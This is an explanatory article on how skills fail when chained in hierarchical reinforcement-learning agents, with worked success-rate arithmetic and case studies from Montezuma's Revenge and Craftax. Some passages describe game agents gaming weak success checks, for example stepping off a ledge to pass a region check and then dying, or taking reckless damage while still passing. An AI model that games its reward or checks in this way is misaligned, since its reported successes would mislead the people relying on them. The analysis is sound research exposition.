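# How learned skills fail inside hierarchical reinforcement-learning agents, and how their success is measured when skills are chained

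## What a skill is and what its success rate counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At every time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. Long tasks are hard to learn this way. A robot arm that receives twenty motor commands a second needs hundreds of them to fetch a cup from a drawer, and if the reward arrives only at the end, random exploration will almost never find it.

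Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the work between two levels. The lower level is a library of skills, each a smaller policy that carries out one part of the task. The upper level is a planner that chooses which skill to run next. A skill may be a trained neural network or a hand-written program, and the planner may be a learned policy, a symbolic planner or a language model. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), describes the main attraction, which is that a task with hundreds of small steps can require only a handful of decisions at the upper level.

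A kitchen robot is told to bring the blue cup from the top drawer. Its planner calls four skills in turn: open the drawer, grasp the cup, lift it out, and set it on the table. Engineers usually describe how reliable each skill is by its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. That rate depends on the states the attempts started from and the test used to judge success, and both can differ a good deal from what the robot encounters in the kitchen.

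### Skills as options

The standard definition of a skill comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), where it is called an option. An option consists of an initiation set I (the states in which it may start), a policy π, and a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option ends when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. For the kitchen robot's first skill, the initiation set might contain the states in which the drawer is shut and its handle is within reach, and β might be 0 until the drawer is out far enough and 1 from then on.

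In the simplest arrangement, called call-and-return, the planner picks a skill, lets it run until it stops, and then picks again.

A skill that never reached its goal would run forever under this arrangement, so designers usually add a time limit. Sutton and colleagues allowed for options that time out, and Klissarov and colleagues list a maximum number of steps among the common design choices. *Learning High-level Representations from Demonstrations* (Andersen, Vrancx and Bou-Ammar, 2018) presents a typical two-level agent, whose options end when the agent comes within a set distance of the subgoal, the step budget runs out, or the episode ends.

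Many designers assume that a skill can start in any state, as Klissarov and colleagues observe, and Andersen and colleagues excluded from the initiation set only the states in which the skill's subgoal already held. An initiation set this broad does not rule out the states from which the skill will fail.

### Ground states, abstract states and operators

The ground state of the kitchen describes it in full, including every joint angle of the arm, the position of each cup, how many centimetres the drawer is out, and how fast everything is moving. Searching for a plan at that level of detail is impractical, so many planners use an abstract state, a short list of facts such as "the drawer is open" or "the robot holds the cup".

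Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, give these facts an exact meaning. Each symbol is the name of a set of ground states, together with a test that the robot can run to find out whether the current state belongs to the set. "The drawer is open" could name all the states in which the drawer is out by 15 centimetres or more. Running all the tests on a ground state s yields the abstract state, and the function that does this is the abstraction function φ:

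φ(s) = the set of facts whose tests come out true in s.

Many ground states share one abstract state by design. In an example from *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a book can lie at many positions while "the book is on the table" stays true. Leaving out the exact position does no harm as long as none of the planner's decisions depend on it. In practice, the robot also has no direct access to s and must estimate the facts from its sensors.

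The planner also needs a description of what each skill does, and this is the operator. It names the preconditions, the facts that must hold beforehand, and the effects, the facts that the skill should make true or false. For grasping the cup, the preconditions might be "drawer open", "cup in drawer" and "hand empty". The skill adds "holding cup" and removes "hand empty". The predicted result is then simple set arithmetic:

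new abstract state = (old abstract state − removed facts) ∪ added facts.

Facts not listed in the operator's effects keep their old values. A planner builds a plan by ordering operators so that the effects of earlier ones satisfy the preconditions of later ones.

The rule that everything else stays put is an assumption about the skill. Konidaris and colleagues justify it with an idealised skill that drives certain variables to their targets and leaves all others alone, which is reasonable for a robot with one or two grippers in a large room. Andersen and colleagues likewise assume that an agent can learn to reach each subgoal without disturbing unrelated ones. An arm reaching into a crowded drawer may well disturb other objects, and the operator will not show those changes.

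Many systems derive their success check directly from the operator. They apply φ to the state where the skill ended and count a success if the intended facts have changed.

### Stopping, passing the check and leaving a usable state

Quartey points out that a skill can end through success, a time-out or a failure, so the fact that it ended doesn't show that it had its intended effects. For example, when the robot's drawer-opening skill returns control to the planner, the drawer may be open, or the skill may have run out of steps after the gripper slipped off the handle.

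The success check is meant to distinguish these endings, and how well it does so depends on how strict it is. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) trains a simulated arm to pick up a cube using separate skills for reaching, grasping and lifting. Reaching counts as successful once the gripper is within 4 centimetres of the cube. Grasping counts as successful only if, for two consecutive steps, both finger pads are touching the cube and the cube has risen by more than 5 millimetres. A check that tested only whether the gripper had closed would also count closing on air as a success.

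A skill can pass a strict check and still leave the robot unable to carry out the next skill. Suppose the drawer has come out 16 centimetres. It passes the 15-centimetre test for being open, which satisfies the precondition of the grasping operator, but the robot's hand needs 20 centimetres to get in. The abstract state matches the plan, but the grasping skill cannot work from the underlying ground state.

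Konidaris and colleagues state the exact condition for a safe hand-off between two skills. Let Z be the set of states in which the robot might begin. The first skill can certainly run if Z lies wholly inside its initiation set I₁. Let Z₁ be the set of all states in which that skill might end after starting anywhere in Z. The second skill can certainly follow if and only if Z₁ lies wholly inside its own initiation set I₂. Partial overlap is not enough. If the drawer sometimes opens 25 centimetres and sometimes 16, the plan will succeed on some runs and fail on others.

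With a learned skill nobody has usually written I₂ down. It is whatever region the policy happens to work from, and that depends heavily on the starting states it saw in training. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*

According to a 2026 paper, the agent has to judge whether the current state is a valid start for the next skill, as well as whether it is a plausible end for the last one. The paper proposes a separate readiness test for each pair of skills. Readiness has to depend on the pair because a drawer pulled out 16 centimetres is open enough for dropping in a teaspoon but may not be open enough for another skill.

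### Four kinds of failure

A wrong-object failure occurs when a skill acts on something other than the object it was told to act on. For example, a robot told to take the blue cup from a drawer might take a white one instead. If the success check tests only whether the robot is holding a cup, the attempt counts as a success. Quartey similarly notes that several books may fit the description "red book", so software that correctly recognises a red book may still select the wrong one.

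A side effect is any change a skill makes besides the intended one. For example, an arm reaching for a cup might knock over a glass. If the abstract state includes no facts about the glass, φ has the same value as after a clean grasp. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term for whatever the previous skill changed that the next one does not need. An open drawer is then a side effect if the next skill must put a bowl on top of the cabinet, but a precondition if it must put the bowl in the drawer.

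In chance failure, the simplest of the four, a skill starts from a suitable state and runs as usual but still fails, for example because a cup slips. To plan with such skills, Konidaris and colleagues replace sets of states with probability distributions over states, so that a plan has a probability of success instead of being either feasible or not.

In a hand-off failure, a skill passes its check but ends in a state from which the next skill cannot work, as with the drawer at 16 centimetres. *LodeStar* (2025), a paper on robot hands, lists the usual remedies, which are to train the later skill on the states where the earlier one ends or to shape the earlier skill's reward so that it ends in a better state.

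Retrying a skill helps when it failed by chance, but may do nothing for hand-off failures, where an earlier skill leaves the scene in a state the next one can't handle. Wagh and colleagues gave a simulated robot eight attempts at a skill. This raised success from 0.35 to 1.00 when the robot started from a clean scene, but all eight attempts failed when it started from the states that earlier skills had left behind.

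A hand-off failure depends on both the skill that ran before and the skill that runs next. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, tested a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. After the robot had opened the middle drawer of a cabinet, its skill for pushing a plate failed all ten times, even with the arm back in its starting pose, because the arm hit the drawer. With the drawer closed again, the same skill succeeded all ten times. The skill for turning on the stove succeeded every time even with the drawer open.

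The categories can overlap. The fallen glass is immediately a side effect, and it later causes a hand-off failure if it lies where the robot must set down the cup.

### Isolated, conditional and chain success rates

The isolated success rate of a skill is how often it succeeds from prepared starting states. To test grasping, for example, an experimenter might pull a drawer fully open and put the arm in its usual pose. The conditional success rate is how often the skill succeeds within a chain, given that every earlier skill counted as successful. The chain success rate is how often the whole sequence succeeds.

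If a chain succeeds exactly when every skill in it passes its check, its rate is the product of the conditional rates. Write E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ for the events that the first, second and last skills pass. Then

P(E₁ and E₂ and … and Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(Eₙ given all the earlier ones).

The conditional success rates of the skills in a chain always multiply to the chain's overall success rate, whether or not the skills' failures are independent. For the cube-lifting arm of Nouri and colleagues, 20 of 450 runs failed at reaching, 38 of the remaining 430 failed at grasping, and 6 of the remaining 392 failed at lifting, so 386 runs succeeded. The conditional rates are 430/450, 392/430 and 386/392. When they are multiplied, the intermediate counts cancel, leaving 386/450, or about 86%.

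A long chain of skills can fail often even when the hand-offs between them cause no failures. If ten skills each succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the chain to succeed 90% of the time, each skill would need a success rate of about 99%.

That calculation uses one success rate per skill, regardless of the starting states from which it was measured. Isolated rates can stand in for conditional ones only if each skill succeeds as often from the states its predecessors leave as from its prepared starts. Otherwise, the product of the isolated rates matches the product of the conditional rates only when a gain at one step happens to offset a loss at another. A later skill can do better in the chain than in isolation because the runs in which the first skill succeeds may be the easy ones, with a drawer that slides smoothly and a cup near the front.

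For the cube-lifting arm the substitution is not far off.

| Skill | Isolated rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| Grasp | 0.940 | 0.912 |
| Lift | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Product | 0.907 | 0.858 |

Hand-offs cannot explain all of the five-point gap, because reaching runs first and its two rates still differ, having come from different test runs. Nouri and colleagues had also trained grasping and lifting on states in which the preceding skill had actually ended, which probably explains why so little success was lost at the hand-offs.

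Without such training, the loss can be large. The skills that Zhang and colleagues tested succeeded 98.0% of the time in isolation, but only 14.2% of the time over 640 hand-offs in which they ran directly after another skill. Returning the arm to its starting pose raised the success rate to 82.8%, and putting displaced objects back as well raised it to 92.8%. Most of the drop in this case therefore came from where the previous skill had left the arm, and much of the rest came from the objects it had moved.

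Wagh and colleagues routinely reset the arm between skills, but success still fell sharply along the chain. They focused on ten chains of three skills in simulated kitchens, deliberately chosen because the full chain succeeded at most 30% of the time. The skills averaged 0.79 in isolation, which would suggest a chain success rate of around 0.49. Instead, 0.885 of the runs got through the first skill, 0.343 through the second and 0.076 through the third. Dividing each figure by the one before gives conditional success rates of roughly 0.39 for the second skill and 0.22 for the third. The rate for the third skill is based on the few runs that reached it, so its confidence interval is wider than the total number of runs would suggest.

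If the success check misses a failure, all three rates count it as a success. Suppose the check for grasping accepts any cup. A run that delivers the white cup instead of the blue one then passes at every step and raises the isolated, conditional and chain rates, along with any estimate that the planner bases on them. Only a separate test at the end that checks for the blue cup on the table would count that run as a failure.

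## Montezuma's Revenge: counting a move to a new region as success

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player guides an explorer through the rooms of a pyramid. The explorer climbs ladders, collects keys, unlocks doors, dodges skulls and spiders, and crosses bridges that vanish and reappear on a timer. The explorer loses a life by falling too far or touching a monster.

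Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge. In the opening room, the explorer must climb down several ladders and get past a skull to reach a key worth 100 points, and opening a door with it earns another 300. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much future reward each button press will bring, learned to play many other Atari games well but scored 0 on this one (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016, *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

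Researchers therefore gave the agent goals that it could reach in a few seconds, such as touching a ladder or moving to the next part of the room. The agent learned a separate skill for each goal, with its own reward, and a planner chose the order of the skills. The agent could then start learning long before it scored a point, but it learned whatever behavior passed the designers' check for success.

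### Reaching an object

Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, h-DQN, has two networks. The upper one receives the screen and picks an object, such as a ladder, the key or a door. The lower one receives the screen with that object's location marked, and chooses button presses until the explorer reaches the object or the episode ends. A program checks whether the explorer has reached the object, using an object detector that the researchers built for the game. The lower network gets a reward when this check is passed, while the upper network learns from the game's own points.

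The check tests only for contact. The right-hand door was among the first goals the agent learned to reach, well before it could fetch the key. Each visit counted as a success, although without the key the door stays shut and gives no points. This did little lasting harm, because the points steered the upper network towards the key. By the end of training the agent was scoring about 400 points an episode, the combined value of the key and one door.

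In one test run, the upper network first chose the key, and the explorer ran into the skull and died. The network then chose the bottom-right ladder, and from there the explorer reached the key and then the door. The key skill failed from the room's starting point and worked from the ladder, though a single run is weak evidence.

### Regions and the falling explorer

The upper network of h-DQN still had to learn from raw screens. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (Roderick, Grimm and Tellex, 2018) instead gave its planner an abstract state of twelve attributes. One is the explorer's location, given as the room and a square in a 3×3 grid of equal squares laid over the screen. The others are the number of keys in hand, the status of each of four keys and the status of each of six doors.

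A skill in this system is an intended change of abstract state, for example from the top-middle square to the one below it. The skill runs until the abstract state changes in any way, the game ends or 500 steps have passed. With φ for the abstraction function, as before, its reward at each step is

r = 1 if φ(new ground state) = the intended abstract state, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the explorer stands on a ledge and the planner selects the square below as the goal. The quickest way to earn the reward is to step off the ledge. The explorer enters the square in mid-air, φ takes the intended value, and the skill passes its check. A moment later the explorer hits the ground and dies, which is a hand-off failure.

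Roderick and colleagues prevented this by changing φ so that the abstract state keeps the old square while the explorer is falling. A skill then earns its reward only if the explorer lands alive. The designers knew about falling and wrote it into the abstraction by hand, so the fix doesn't cover other dangers that the twelve attributes leave out.

The agent's position within a room can cause a similar planning error. In another of the paper's examples, a wall divides room A, with the door to room B on one side and the door to room C on the other. The agent has walked from B into A and, on other occasions, from A into C, so the planner includes a route from B to C through A. The skill for entering A passes its check even though it leaves the agent on the wrong side of the wall. The paper recommends splitting A into two abstract states. More generally, it advises making the abstraction as close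 to Markovian as possible, so that what can happen next depends on the current abstract state and not on how the agent got there.

This agent never got past the timed traps. Its planner learned that two squares were connected only after the explorer had passed from one to the other, and it relied on random button presses to discover such passages. Random presses never got the explorer across a vanishing bridge, so the agent never created a skill for crossing one. It found only 6 of the 24 rooms, exactly those that a player can visit without passing a timed trap. An agent that sought out unfamiliar screens, without any hierarchy, had found 15. Even a successful crossing would have been hard to represent in the planner, because the abstract state does not include time, so the same skill called from the same square would work or fail depending on when it was called.

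The comparison reversed when the game ended at the first death. An agent with several lives can take the key and then let the explorer die, which returns the explorer to the room's entrance, near the doors, still holding the key. When there is only one life, the explorer has to walk back. Roderick and colleagues' agent managed this and again found six rooms, while DQN and the novelty-seeking agent never left the first. Roderick and colleagues based each result on a single training run.

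### Staying in the region

In *Learning Abstract Models for Strategic Exploration and Fast Reward Transfer*, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the success check itself to deal with falls. Their abstract state also records the explorer's position on a grid, with much smaller cells, plus its room and the objects it has picked up. They describe a jump over a hole as three abstract states: the cliff edge, the air above the hole, and the ground on the far side. Walking off the cliff reliably takes the explorer from the edge into the air, but no skill can take it from there to the far side.

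In their system, the skill earns 1 for each time step the explorer spends in the intended cell, and an attempt succeeds only if the total reaches 4. A falling explorer soon drops out of the cell, so walking off the cliff fails the check. Unlike the special rule for falling, this test works without identifying the specific danger, provided that the danger takes effect quickly. Stepping onto a bridge that vanishes a few seconds later would presumably still count as a success.

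The planner may use a skill only once the skill's success rate over the last 100 attempts reaches 1 − δ. The experiments used δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, which require success rates of 95% and 90%. After accepting a skill, the agent freezes the network so that later training cannot change it, and stops making random exploratory moves.

Freezing addressed a problem in the earlier work by Roderick and colleagues, whose skills shared all but the last layer of one network, so training one skill could damage another. In *Venture*, another Atari game, their agent's score fell sharply after about 30 million frames. They attributed this to training on new rooms, which had overwritten skills the agent needed for scoring. Liu and colleagues blame the shared layers for that system's poor results. Their agent trains a separate network whenever none of its existing skills can make the new move reliably.

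After 2 billion frames, the agent averaged 7,625 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, slightly below the 8,152 of a leading agent without skills. In *Pitfall!*, a jungle game with equally rare rewards, it averaged 9,960, compared with 6,464 for human players. It had an advantage over most competing agents because it read the explorer's position from the game's memory. Go-Explore, a system developed at the same time that used similar information, scored about 15 times as much in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so this agent is interesting more for its reusable skills than for its score.

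A check for success can also be too strict. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) built an agent that creates its own goals from unfamiliar screens. The agent works out which parts of the image made each screen unfamiliar and writes a check that compares only those parts. The researchers tested this against a check that compares the whole image, using the same fixed set of goal screens for both. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with the whole-image check scored 0, and those with the partial check scored about 1,100. The researchers think so few states pass the whole-image check that the skills have almost nothing to learn from.

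The partial checks also have weaknesses. One covers only the explorer's position on the screen, so it passes in several different rooms. That makes the skill reusable, but a planner that needs the explorer in a particular room can't rely on it. Bagaria and colleagues also found goals that depend on things outside the agent's control, such as moving enemies. A skill with such a goal could pass its check because an enemy happened to walk into place.

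### AgentOWL: a planner that predicts which goals will hold

The agents described so far plan over places and objects that the designers or the agent marked out on the screen. In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) tested AgentOWL, which instead builds its abstract state from its goals, on *Montezuma's Revenge* and two similar games. They picked a few rooms in each game, made touching each object in them a goal, and ordered the goals by difficulty. Object-recognition software gives the agent the types and positions of the objects on the screen.

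If gᵢ(s) is 1 when goal i holds in ground state s and 0 when it does not, the abstract state is the list

f(s) = (g₁(s), g₂(s), g₃(s), …).

Each skill has one goal. It runs until it reaches that goal or runs out of time, and it can press buttons or call skills that the agent learned earlier. A skill counts as mastered when it has reached its goal in more than half of its last 100 executions.

A success rate measured over 100 executions is imprecise. A skill with a true rate of 45% will still succeed more than 50 times in about 13% of such batches. Since the window moves forward with every execution, a skill with a true rate slightly below the threshold is likely to cross it eventually by luck.

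AgentOWL also learns a world model, which predicts the abstract state in which a skill will end. For skill o, started in ground state s, the prediction has two parts:

p(f′ | s) = p(fₒ′ | s) × ∏ p(fᵢ′ | fₒ′, s), with the product taken over all i ≠ o.

The model predicts whether the skill will reach its own goal and then, given that result, what will happen to each of the other goals. Each prediction combines several short programs, with weights that the agent fits to its experience. A language model proposes the conditions under which a skill should work, such as "the player is touching this platform". Another program always predicts failure, and its weight stays almost fixed. Without it, the model might predict after a few early successes that the skill never fails.

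The model initially predicts that the other goals will not change. This is a softer version of the rule for operators. Programs that predict "no change" typically start with a weight of 0.5 and programs that predict a change with 0.001, but experience can shift these weights. The prediction of no change is often wrong in these games. An explorer who moves from one platform to another is no longer touching the first, so one goal becomes false whenever another becomes true. Until the agent learns such side effects from data, its model will predict that both goals hold.

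After a predicted failure, the model marks every goal except the skill's own as unknown, because a failed skill may leave the explorer almost anywhere, while a successful one ends in a fairly narrow set of states. Marking the goals as unknown reflects this uncertainty better than leaving them unchanged, but it makes planning beyond a failure difficult.

To predict the next skill in a plan, the model needs a full ground state again, because the programs use object positions. AgentOWL gets one from a table that stores a single ground state for each abstract state. If the plan reaches "touching the left ladder", the model continues from the one stored screen in which the explorer touched that ladder. The skull may be at the far end of the room in that screen but right beside the ladder in the actual game. Konidaris and colleagues' condition for a safe hand-off covers every state in which the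 earlier skill might end, whereas the table uses a single state to represent them all. When the table has no entry, the model leaves the object positions blank and stops the imagined run if a program needs them.

These shortcuts affect how the agent explores more than how it finally plays. For each new goal, AgentOWL trains one policy inside the model, where a run lasts at most four steps, and another in the real game. The model's policy makes all the choices at first, so an over-optimistic model wastes attempts. That policy's share of the choices falls to zero over 10,000 samples, after which the agent relies on what it learned in the game itself.

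When the agent has no good way of reaching a goal, a language model picks another goal that the agent can already reach. AgentOWL then adds a skill that starts there and aims for the original goal.

### Skills that change while the planner learns

AgentOWL trains skills at several levels together, so the lower skills change while the higher ones are learning to use them. A higher skill learns from stored records, each listing a starting state, the lower skill called there, and the state where that skill ended. When the lower skill improves, the old records no longer match its behavior.

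If the success rate of a skill for jumping to a rope rose steadily from 0 to 80% over 1,000 recorded calls, the records would average 40%, half the current rate. A higher skill that learned from them would prefer a ladder that works 50% of the time, even though the rope is now much better. When a skill is forgotten, as in *Venture*, the average is instead too high, because the records come from a time when the skill worked better.

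Piriyakulkij and colleagues deal with this by discarding data. A skill counts as stable once it has trained on 20,000 samples or succeeds more than 50% of the time. If an episode contains a call to any unstable skill, the higher skill does not learn from that episode. The lower skill can still learn from its own part of the episode if every skill it called was stable.

A skill that has trained on 20,000 samples and succeeds 5% of the time is stable under this rule. The rule suits its purpose, because a skill that has stopped improving gives consistent records, from which the higher skill can learn to avoid it. AgentOWL also uses the rule to decide when to request a stepping stone, which it does when all its skills for a goal are stable and none succeeds more than half the time. But a stable skill may still fail most of the time, so a planner that treated stable skills as reliable would make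 serious errors.

The other half of the rule is less strict than it looks, because AgentOWL keeps training a skill that has passed 50% whenever a higher skill calls it. The skill may still be improving towards 90%, so the target still moves, though less than before. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by freezing each accepted skill, which also prevents it from improving. In 2016, Kulkarni and colleagues took a simpler precaution. They trained the lower network on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps before the upper network began to learn.

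### Results in the games and from new starting points

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared AgentOWL with three other agents in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!*, the detective game *Private Eye* and a simulated block-stacking task. The first was an improved DQN that learned each goal separately, the second was a DQN that used one network for all the goals, and the third could call earlier skills but had no world model. They trained each agent three times and counted how many goals it had mastered under the 50% rule.

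AgentOWL had mastered the most goals for most of training. In some environments, the agents without skills led early on but levelled off at far fewer goals because they never found a sequence of button presses that reached the harder ones. AgentOWL still did best when the order of the goals was shuffled.

When either the language model's stepping stones or the stability rule was removed, the agent mostly needed more data and often mastered fewer goals. The exception was *Private Eye*, where removing the stability rule made little difference. With three runs per setting, the evidence that changing skills spoil the data for the level above them is reasonable but not overwhelming.

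Another experiment tested which skills improve when an agent trains on one distant goal. An agent already trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* kept its world model, but all its skills were reset to random networks, and it was then trained only to touch the key. Skills for objects along the route to the key recovered high success rates, while those for objects elsewhere stayed poor. A skill's reliability thus depends on how often higher skills require it.

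*Private Eye* always begins in the same place, so every skill had trained on episodes that began there. The most telling test moved the starting point and tried three goals that the agent had already mastered, 100 times each.

| Agent | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DQN with one shared network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AgentOWL | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
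| AgentOWL with a skill for returning to the old start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On goal 1, the mastered skill did worse than random button presses. The agent then learned one more skill, travelling from the new start to the old one, and reached all three goals every time without further training on the goals themselves. This is good evidence that the agent can combine skills. It also shows how narrow the original skills were, since the new skill brought the explorer back to where they already worked.

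In block stacking, the robot arm had to put a red block on a green one. Each block could start in any of four positions, and the agents trained on 15 of the 16 combinations. On the remaining one, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts and an ordinary DQN in 73. AgentOWL had already learned to lift the red block from each of its positions and to place it on the green block in each of its positions, so its skills could already manage the hand-off from lifting to placing in the new combination.

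### What a 50% threshold means for a chain

Suppose a plan needs three skills in a row, each of which has only just passed the 50% mastery threshold. If their failures are independent and the agent gets one attempt at each, the plan succeeds 12.5% of the time (0.5³). At Liu and colleagues' thresholds of 90% and 95%, the same plan would succeed 73% (0.9³) and 86% (0.95³) of the time.

A planner that can retry a failed skill does much better. If failures do no damage, each skill succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. Some failures are fatal, however, and Liu and colleagues ended the episode whenever the explorer lost a life. If half of all failures are fatal, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, ends the episode with probability 0.25 and allows another try with probability 0.25.

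| Attempts allowed per skill | Three-skill chain, no failure fatal | Three-skill chain, half of failures fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.244 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.909 | 0.295 |
| No limit | 1.000 | 0.296 |

If failures are harmless, allowing five attempts turns a poor plan into a good one, but if they are fatal, the chance of success stays below 30% however many attempts the planner allows. The success rate is 50% in both columns, so a planner also needs information about how a skill fails. Liu and colleagues' planner records only how often a skill reaches the intended cell and treats all other outcomes alike. AgentOWL's world model marks the other goals as unknown after a failure and allows only four steps, so it can seldom predict a successful retry and may undervalue plans that would work in the real game.

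The calculation also assumes that each new attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. But a skill can average 50% by always working from half of its starting states and never from the rest. *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!* are deterministic in their standard form, so a frozen skill that fails once will fail the same way if it starts again from exactly the same ground state. A retry then helps only if the failed attempt has moved the explorer or the monsters.

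The three *Private Eye* skills come close to this pattern. They worked every time from the old start, but 2%, 1% and 26% of the time from the new one. If the two starts were equally common, the skills' success rates would be 51%, 50.5% and 63%, and all three would count as mastered, even though retrying the first two from the new start would almost never have worked.

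## Craftax: skills that reach the goal at too high a cost

The explorer in *Montezuma's Revenge* mostly has to reach the right place alive. In the survival game Craftax, supplies matter as much as position, and nearly every useful action uses something up. A skill can achieve its goal and still make the rest of the plan fail by using too much wood, iron or health.

In *Craftax* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues released two versions of the game for research. The smaller one, Craftax-Classic, is a rewrite of Crafter that runs faster. Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft that *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced. The player walks around a 64-by-64 grid of grassland, forest, lakes and mountains, gathers materials, makes tools, and must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy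 Gradient Algorithms* (2026), an episode ends after 10,000 steps, or earlier if the player runs out of health or touches lava.

The full version, Craftax, has nine floors connected by ladders. The floor below the starting one is a dungeon, and the next is the Gnomish Mines. According to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), the player starts with 9 points each of health, food, drink and energy, and carries injuries and supplies from floor to floor. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world, so an agent cannot memorise a route as it can in an Atari game.

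Craftax is hard. In the 2024 tests by Matthews and colleagues, agents often entered the dungeon but almost never the mines, and ten times as much training barely helped. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward.

### Planning for an iron pickaxe

*SCALAR* presented a hierarchical agent of the same name in 2025, and an extended version followed in March 2026. A language model reads a tutorial for the game and proposes operators. A symbolic planner puts them in order, and reinforcement learning trains a skill for each. The language model works only between training runs, so it never chooses the agent's moves.

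One of the goals is to collect a diamond in Craftax-Classic. The player must gather wood, build a crafting table, make a pickaxe, mine stone, build a furnace, and make better pickaxes until an iron one can break the diamond loose. The operator for making the iron pickaxe looks like this:

| Part of the operator | Contents |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron; a crafting table and a furnace nearby |
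| Positive effect | 1 iron pickaxe |
| Negative effects | 1 wood, 1 coal and 1 iron disappear |

This abstract state contains quantities as well as true-or-false facts, so the planner predicts the result of a skill by arithmetic:

new amount = old amount − amount consumed + amount gained.

An agent with 3 wood, 1 coal and 1 iron should therefore end up with 2 wood, no coal, no iron and a pickaxe. For skills that can run several times, SCALAR writes each requirement as a·n + b, where n is the number of repetitions, a is the amount used up each time, and b is the amount that must be present but is not used up. Mining n stones requires a wooden pickaxe, for which a = 0 and b = 1, because the same pickaxe can mine every stone.

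The planner works backwards from the goal. The diamond requires an iron pickaxe, the pickaxe requires iron, and the search continues until it reaches things the agent can gather without tools. The planner also adds up the amounts that later skills will consume. If the operator for the pickaxe understates the iron needed, the planner will send the agent to make the pickaxe with too little iron.

An agent may build a crafting table and then walk away, so SCALAR marks effects like being near a table as temporary and replaces them with the materials needed to produce them again. In an example from its developers, a table takes 4 wood, and a pickaxe takes 2 wood, 1 iron and a nearby table. The planner treats the pickaxe as needing 6 wood and 1 iron, so the agent can build a new table wherever it is. This avoids one kind of hand-off failure but uses some extra wood.

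### What the success check leaves out

The language model also writes the code that decides when a skill has finished. Its instructions are to find the operator's main gain and test whether the agent has reached the required amount. For example, the skill for collecting one piece of iron finishes when the agent has at least one piece. The code does not check whether what the skill used up matches the operator's negative effects, which the planner treats as correct.

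The operator can also leave out a cost altogether. The abstract state that SCALAR gives the language model for Craftax-Classic lists inventory items and achievements, but not health. Suppose two runs of the iron-collecting skill both start with full health:

| | Before | Careful run | Reckless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Health | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Nearest zombie | far away | far away | next to the agent |
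| Success check | | passes | passes |

A zombie's blow normally takes away 2 points of health, so in the reckless run the next one ends the episode. The abstract state is the same in both cases, so the planner calls the skill for making the pickaxe either way. Losing health is a side effect of collecting iron, and here it leads to a hand-off failure.

The reward for each skill does include a penalty for losing health, which gives the agent some reason to be careful, but the penalty is the same for every point lost. In the reward that comes with the game, Matthews and colleagues subtract 0.1 for each point of damage and give 1 for a basic achievement such as collecting iron. An agent that loses 7 points while getting its first iron therefore still gains 0.3. A safer route would earn more, but taking the damage earns more than not getting the iron at all. A fixed penalty also can't reflect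 that the last 2 points of health matter far more than the first 2 if the next skill involves a fight.

### Training a skill on what happens after it ends

SCALAR addresses this problem by counting the rewards of later skills when it trains earlier ones. It uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. An action's advantage measures how much better or worse than expected it turned out.

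To calculate it, the agent learns a value function V, which estimates the total future reward from each state. If the agent receives reward r at step t and moves from state s(t) to s(t+1), its surprise at that step is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)),

and the advantage adds up the surprises from that step on, giving less weight to later ones:

A(t) = δ(t) + (γλ)δ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

Here γ discounts future rewards, and λ controls how far into the future the sum effectively extends. SCALAR's main version uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8.

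If training treats the end of a skill as the end of the world, the sum stops there and the value of the final state is zero. The careful and reckless runs then look equally good, apart from the health penalty. When the sum runs on into the next skill, the surprise at the boundary becomes

δ(T) = r(T) + γV₂(s(T+1)) − V₁(s(T)),

where T is the last step of the first skill, V₁ is that skill's value function and V₂ is the next skill's. Suppose that V₂ is 0.8 after the careful run and 0.1 after the reckless one. The term γV₂ is then 0.792 in the first case and 0.099 in the second, so finishing in good health earns a bonus of about 0.69. Nobody has to specify how much health is enough, because the next skill's value function supplies the answer.

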